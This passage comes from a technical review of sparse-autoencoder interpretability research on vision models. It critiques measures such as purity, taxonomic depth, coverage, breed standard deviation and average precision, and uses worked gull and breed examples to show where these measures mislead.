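Missing labels cause errors in the other direction, by making purity too low. Suppose a feature fires on 100 pictures that all contain a boat, but annotators labelled the boat in only 60 of them. Its purity for "boat" would be 0.60, even though every picture contains one. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues warn that the labels are incomplete and may not match what the SAE has learned, so neither a high nor a low score proves whether a feature stands for one concept. They use the scores mainly to compare SPARC with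 USAE, since both are scored against the same labels. This is reasonable as long as missing labels affect both methods about equally. They might not if one method learned more features for small or background objects, which annotators are probably more likely to overlook.

### When classes are the wrong unit

Complete labels wouldn't solve every problem, because a feature may represent something other than a class. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) faced this problem in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, a study of vision transformers trained on 100 ImageNet classes. They added a term to the training loss that made neighbouring units similar, and tested whether single units became more selective. Their selectivity score, based on class entropy, runs from 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes to 1 for a unit that responds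 to only one. It barely changed, from 0.234 to 0.236.

They caution that classes may be too coarse to identify a feature that responds to a single texture or part found in many of them. A feature for the stripes on zebras, tigers and shirts would score as badly on purity and entropy as the white-throat feature imagined earlier, even if it responded reliably to stripes.

The same study also scored SAE features, and got averages of only 0.021 to 0.026. Firing frequency probably explains much of this. In the SAEs for the ordinary network, about 1,304 of the 1,536 features were active at once, or 85%. A feature that fired equally strongly on 85% of the images would have to cover at least 85 of the 100 classes, so its score couldn't exceed

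$$1 - \frac{\log 85}{\log 100} = 0.035$$

The low scores therefore say little about whether a sparser SAE would find selective features in the same network.

Ranka and colleagues suggest an embedding-based score such as MS as an independent test, since it doesn't depend on classes. It would help with features for unlabeled things whose images look alike as a whole. It may not help with a feature for stripes, because a zebra and a striped shirt have little else in common. A feature for a shared trait like this may score low on both MS and purity, as a noisy feature would. To tell the two apart, researchers need labels for the trait itself, or at least a way to compare only the parts of the images where the feature fires.

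## Features for breeds, families and body parts

Some features respond to a whole family of species, such as gulls, and others to a body part, such as webbed feet. To find out how specific these features are, researchers have compared them with category trees and body-part labels.

### Placing features in the tree of life

Biologists sort species into nested ranks: kingdom, phylum, class, order, family, genus and species. Pach and colleagues used this tree of ranks to score the features of an SAE that they trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of photographs of living things. They took the 16 images that activated each feature most strongly and found the lowest common ancestor of every pair, which is the smallest group that contains both species. A group's depth is the number of steps down from the root of the tree, from 1 for a kingdom to 7 for a species. A feature's score is the average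 depth over all 120 pairs.

For example, a Western Gull and a California Gull belong to the same genus, so the depth of their common ancestor is 6. A gull and a tern share a family (5), a gull and a puffin share an order (4), and a gull and a Mallard share only the class of birds (3). Two pictures of the same species count as 7. The table shows the scores for some invented sets of top images.

| The 16 top images | Average depth |
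|---|---|
| One gull species | 7.0 |
| Four gull species of one genus, four images each | 6.2 |
| 16 species of one family, each from a different genus | 5.0 |
| One gull species and one warbler species, eight images each | 4.9 |

The last two scores are almost the same, although one set comes from a feature for a family and the other from a feature for a trait that a gull and a warbler share. No pair in the last set has a common ancestor at the family or order level. Each pair has a depth of either 7 or 3, which the average does not show.

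Pach and colleagues used a Matryoshka SAE and matched the sizes of its nested feature subsets to the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the dataset.

| Level | Features up to this level | Matching rank and its depth | Average depth | Average MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Kingdom, 1 | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 16 | Phylum, 2 | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 69 | Class, 3 | 3.85 | 0.09 |
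| 3 | 359 | Order, 4 | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1,536 | Family, 5 | 4.06 | 0.24 |

Pach and colleagues conclude that the SAE's levels can line up with the human-made hierarchy, but the match is loose. Depth rises by less than one rank from the first level to the last, and it falls between levels 0 and 1. That fall may not mean much, because level 0 has only three features.

The 16 images can also make a broad feature look narrow. In one part of the training, the three features at level 0 have to reconstruct every photograph by themselves, so they probably fire on very different organisms. Their average monosemanticity score (MS), which uses all the images, is only 0.06, but their strongest images share a class on average.

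Depth measures ancestry, not appearance. Each Mallard among the top images of a feature like CLIP's feature 511 would therefore lower the feature's depth, even if the feature responded to something that makes Mallards and gulls look alike.

### Categories in ImageNet's hierarchy

WordNet arranges ImageNet's classes in a similar tree, which also includes objects. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) describes each feature by its coverage score and its height. The coverage score, explained earlier, is the share of a category's classes on which the feature fires. Height is the average number of steps from those classes up to the smallest category that contains them all.

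ImageNet has two corgi classes, the Pembroke and the Cardigan. A feature that fires only on these two has a height and coverage of 1. If it also fires on one breed from elsewhere in the tree, the smallest category containing all three is "dog", which has about 120 classes, and the coverage drops to 0.03. Olson, Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that the score may penalise a coherent feature too heavily for one stray class.

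The paper compared several layers of DINOv2. At layer 24, most features fired either on one class or on many dissimilar ones. One exception fired on seven bird species. Its coverage of 0.119 implies a category of 59 classes, presumably all of ImageNet's birds. Features with high coverage became more common in later layers. The paper's discussion attributes the stronger match with categories to early layers, but its results show the opposite. A classifier trained on the earliest layers' summary vectors also learned almost nothing.

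Olson and colleagues used the same model and measures to count 479 features with a coverage above 0.99, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence. Lowering the cut-off to 0.75 raises the count only to 593. This may be because many categories are too small for a score between the two cut-offs, rather than because features tend to cover a category completely or hardly at all. Such a score is possible only in a category of at least five classes. ImageNet has two classes of whale, for example, so any feature that fires on both and nothing else covers the category completely. If the 479 features include some that fire on a single class, which always have a coverage of 1, fewer than 479 represent a group.

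### How a gull feature can come to miss one gull

The number of features for whole categories depends on the SAE as well as on the model. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose all gull pictures share a component of length 10, and pictures of gull A have an additional component of length 1 at right angles to it. All directions in the decoder have length 1. Ignoring the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty, the SAE could represent a picture of gull A in any of these ways:

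| Features that fire on gull A | Squared error | Sum of feature values |
|---|---|---|
| A general gull feature | 1 | 10 |
| The general feature and one for what is special about gull A | 0 | 11 |
| A single feature for gull A, pointing along both components | 0 | 10.05 |

With a penalty of $\lambda$ on the sum of the values, the loss is $1 + 10\lambda$ for the general feature alone, $11\lambda$ for the pair of features and $10.05\lambda$ for the single feature for gull A. The single feature always has a lower loss than the pair, and it has a lower loss than the general feature alone when $\lambda$ is below about 20. It has a similar advantage over the pair in a TopK SAE, because it takes up one of the $k$ places instead of two.

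The general feature can then fire on every gull except gull A. This is called absorption, because the specific feature replaces the general one for that species. If the other species also have components of their own and the SAE is wide enough, every species may get its own feature for the same reason, leaving no pictures on which the general one needs to fire. This is called feature splitting. A wide SAE might therefore contain no general gull feature, even though the model represents much of what gulls have in common.

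Absorption can make the within-group measures misleading. Suppose the invented look-alike feature, which fires on 90% of each gull species, stops firing on gull A because another feature fires there instead. Its within-group AUC for gull A falls from 0.50 to 0.05, and the information it gives about species among gulls rises from zero to 0.56 bits, more than the class-selective feature's 0.50. Someone might wrongly conclude that the feature responds to a trait that gull A lacks.

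To check for absorption, one can project the model's activation vectors onto the general feature's decoder direction. If absorption caused the gap, the projection should be about as large for gull A as for the other gulls (10 in this example). If gull A really lacks the trait, the projection should be smaller. Another sign of absorption is a second feature that fires on gull A and has a similar direction (cosine similarity 0.995 in this example). Neither check is conclusive in a real SAE, where many directions overlap.

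A Matryoshka SAE should have fewer such gaps. When it has to reconstruct a picture from a small subset of its features that includes the general feature but not the one for gull A, leaving the general feature at zero causes a large error.

### Dog and cat breeds in an image generator

Diffusion models generate pictures by starting with noise and removing it step by step. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram investigated where such a model represents details like a dog's breed. They added noise to real photographs, passed them through Stable Diffusion 1.5, and trained a separate TopK SAE on each of several layers. Their main fine-grained dataset was Oxford-IIIT Pet, which has 37 breeds of cat and dog. They pooled each layer's activity over the whole picture, so every feature has one value per photograph.

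The network first compresses a picture to a coarse grid, the bottleneck, and then enlarges it in a series of blocks. To measure how specific the features were, Kim and colleagues took the 1,000 most strongly activated features of each SAE. They calculated the standard deviation of the breed numbers among the ten images that activated each feature most strongly, then averaged the results. A score of zero would mean that each feature's top images all showed a single breed. They also showed GPT-4o the top images of 100 features per layer and asked how fine-grained the images' common pattern was.

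| Layer | Standard deviation of breed numbers | Features that GPT-4o called fine-grained |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9.48 | 25% |
| First enlarging block | 9.90 | 33% |
| Second enlarging block | 8.59 | 47% |
| Third enlarging block | 9.67 | 28% |

The second block had features whose top images showed mostly Persian cats or Newfoundland dogs. In the bottleneck, Kim and colleagues found features for animals on a blanket and for dogs in profile. In the third block, they found features for grass and for black and white coats.

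The score also depended on the amount of noise, where time step 0 means no noise and 1,000 means only noise. For the second block, the score was lowest at step 25 (8.59) and higher at steps 0 (8.99) and 500 (9.53). A plausible reason is that heavy noise hides small differences between breeds before it hides the animal's outline. In DiT, a transformer-based diffusion model, a middle block had the most breed-specific features, with a score of 9.05.

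These scores are close to what random images would produce. If the 37 breeds were equally common, ten random photographs would have a standard deviation of about 10. The average for the best layer is only about 15% lower, and could come from a minority of breed features among many that have little to do with breed. For instance, the average would be 8.6 if 14% of the features had top images of a single breed and the others had random ones.

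The standard deviation also treats breed numbers as quantities, so it can give a look-alike feature a worse score than a feature for two dissimilar breeds. The dataset numbers its breeds alphabetically, with the Birman at 7, the Bombay at 8 and the Ragdoll at 27. A feature whose top images were half Birmans and half Bombays would score 0.5, although Birmans are pale and long-haired and Bombays are black and short-haired. With half Birmans and half Ragdolls, which look very similar, it would score 10, about the same as random images. The standard deviation makes more sense for ImageNet, where neighbouring numbers often belong to related classes. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* uses it there as a clue to how broad a feature is.

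Kim and colleagues also trained classifiers on the layers' activity without an SAE, which gives better evidence for ranking the layers. At step 25, accuracy on the pets was 70.0% for the bottleneck and 88.6% for the second block. At step 200, with more noise, the second block's accuracy fell to 86.9%. These results show that the second block contains more accessible information about breeds, but they don't show that single features carry it.

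The best layer was different for Caltech-101, whose objects are more varied. On this dataset, the bottleneck had the lowest standard deviation (9.35, against 21.33 for the second block) and had features for sailing ships and elephants. Kim and colleagues suggest that overall shape is enough to recognise these objects. A layer that separates ships from elephants well can therefore still be poor at separating similar cat breeds, such as the Birman and the Ragdoll.

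Even in the second block, it's unclear how specific the breed features are. In the examples shown for Persians and Newfoundlands, eight of the nine top images were of the same breed. Comparing the Persian feature's values on Persians with its values on other long-haired cats would show whether the feature separates the two groups.

### Fins, wings and legs

Some features represent a part of the body rather than a class or category. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) tested whether an SAE would find the parts of a fish without labels. To avoid feature splitting, they trained Matryoshka SAEs on DINOv3's patch vectors from 56,300 fish photographs. They then used another 4,600 photographs, in which annotators had outlined ten body parts.

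For each body part, they fitted a simple classifier to each of the SAE's 16,384 features separately and kept the feature with the lowest loss. They used the part labels to choose these features, but not to train the SAE. A biologist without part labels would have to browse the features to find the one for the dorsal fin.

The main score, average precision, is computed from a feature's ranking of all patches and is 1 when every patch showing the part ranks above all other patches. It averaged 0.61 over the ten parts and was at least 0.3 for nine of them. On average, 93% of a feature's 16 highest-valued patches showed the right part, so the features were much purer at the top of the ranking than over its full length.

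The gap between the two scores was even wider in a comparison on ADE20K, a set of scenes with outlines for 150 kinds of object. K-means, an older method that sorts patches into clusters, did better than an ordinary SAE on the top 16 patches, with 79.5% correct compared with 74.8%. But only 2.6% of the object classes reached an average precision of 0.3 with k-means, compared with 41.7% with the SAE.

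Stevens and colleagues also found that the SAE recovered common body parts more reliably than rare ones. The score may partly explain this difference, because even a random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of patches that show the part. They didn't test whether the features help recognise species. A feature that fires on every dorsal fin can't separate species by itself, but it shows where on the fish to look for differences.

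Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, went further and tried to find the traits that distinguish a species. They trained an SAE on DINOv2's representations of BIOSCAN-5M, a collection of insect and other arthropod specimens. For each species and each genus, they counted how often a feature $z$ exceeded a threshold and divided by the number of times any feature did. If $f_s(z)$ is this share for the species and $f_g(z)$ is the share for its whole genus, their rule keeps a feature when

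$$f_s(z) > t, \qquad f_g(z) > t \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_s(z) > f_g(z)$$

where $t$ is a minimum frequency. The rule is meant to find features that fire often on one species and rarely on its close relatives, but it can do the reverse. Suppose a genus has ten equally common species, each photograph activates 100 features, and $t$ is 0.003, one of the values they used.

| The feature fires on | $f_s$ | $f_g$ | Result |
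|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of species A and none of the others | 0.0090 | 0.0009 | Rejected |
| 90% of species A and 85% of each of the others | 0.0090 | 0.00855 | Kept |

The rule rejects the class-selective feature because it is too rare in the genus as a whole, and keeps the look-alike feature because of a difference of five percentage points. Dropping the minimum for the genus and requiring a larger difference would solve both problems.

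Pahuja and colleagues drew boxes around the image regions where the selected features fired, then had a multimodal language model describe what was inside. Three experts rated a sample of descriptions on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.91 with the boxes and 3.15 without them. The ratings support the accuracy of the descriptions, but an accurate description can still apply to many species. In the paper's examples, two spiders from different genera, *Thymoites guanicae* and *Agyneta straminicola*, both received the description "Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented" for their legs.

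Pahuja and colleagues further trained BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for biology, and tested it on photographs of insects taken outdoors. The effect on species recognition was small.

| Further training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.8% |
| Species names | 39.6% |
| Trait descriptions | 39.9% |

Species names alone produced most of the improvement, and the trait descriptions added 0.3 percentage points. Training the newer BioCLIP 2 on the traits raised its accuracy from 55.3% to 56.2%. BioCLIP 2 was not tested separately with species names, because it had already been trained on BIOSCAN-5M.

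### How two traits can identify one gull

Features can work together, as they do in the steering directions for bird species. For example, Lesser Black-backed Gulls have dark backs and yellow legs, Western Gulls have dark backs and pink legs, California Gulls have grey backs and yellowish legs, and Herring Gulls have grey backs and pink legs. Suppose one feature responds to dark backs and another to yellow legs, and each independently fires on 90% of the pictures of species with its trait and 5% of the others.

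| Species | Dark back feature fires | Yellow leg feature fires | Both fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesser Black-backed Gull | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Western Gull | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| California Gull | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Herring Gull | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |

If the four species are equally common, 47% of the pictures that activate either feature show a Lesser Black-backed Gull. Among pictures that activate both, the share is 90%. The dark back feature alone has an AUC of 0.50 for distinguishing Lesser Black-backed Gulls from Western Gulls. If every firing counts as 1, the sum of the two features has an AUC of 0.89.

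When neither feature fires, the bird is most likely a Herring Gull, so a classifier could recognise this species without any feature that fires on it. In principle, $n$ features that are either on or off can distinguish $2^n$ species, so eight perfectly reliable ones would be enough for the 200 species in CUB. Each might fire on about half the species, which would give it a purity of only 0.01. If CLIP's feature 3067 responds to white throats, as has been proposed, it could therefore help to identify a kingfisher even if it also fires on sparrows.

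### Keeping or removing the features of a class

The selective remapping study, from 2024, tested sets of features in CLIP. Its SAE, PatchSAE, has 49,152 features and processes the vector for every patch as well as the one that summarises the picture. To find the features that are most active for a class $c$, the study counts the patches on which each feature $s$ exceeds a small threshold $\tau$, over all images of the class:

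$$a_c[s] = \sum_{i \in c} \sum_j \mathbb{1}\big(h_{i,j}[s] > \tau\big)$$

Here $h_{i,j}[s]$ is the feature's value on patch $j$ of image $i$. The researchers replaced CLIP's activity at one layer with an SAE reconstruction that used only some of the features, then ran the rest of the model to classify the image. They report that these features had a crucial effect on CLIP's predictions and conclude that the features contain information that separates the classes.

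That conclusion applies to the features as a set. In the gull example, a classifier that keeps only the dark back and yellow leg features can still recognise most Lesser Black-backed Gulls. If both are removed, the classifier mistakes these birds for Herring Gulls, so its accuracy on them falls sharply. Yet neither feature is selective for the species. Removing only the dark back feature would make the classifier mistake the birds for California Gulls, and would also harm recognition of Western Gulls. This is another reason to report accuracy on similar classes too.

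The study's ranking also favours features that fire on large regions. Suppose a grass feature fires on 100 patches in half the pictures of a bird species, and a feature for a throat marking fires on three patches in every picture. The grass feature ranks higher because it averages 50 patches per picture and the throat feature averages only 3, even though the throat marking may distinguish the species. Subtracting each feature's average count for similar species would remove much of this advantage, since those species probably appear on grass about as often.

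The study then examined what changes when CLIP adapts to a new classification task by learning a few extra input vectors. Most of the improvement came from new links between existing features and the task's classes, and the features changed only slightly. CLIP might therefore learn to recognise another species of gull without acquiring a feature for it.
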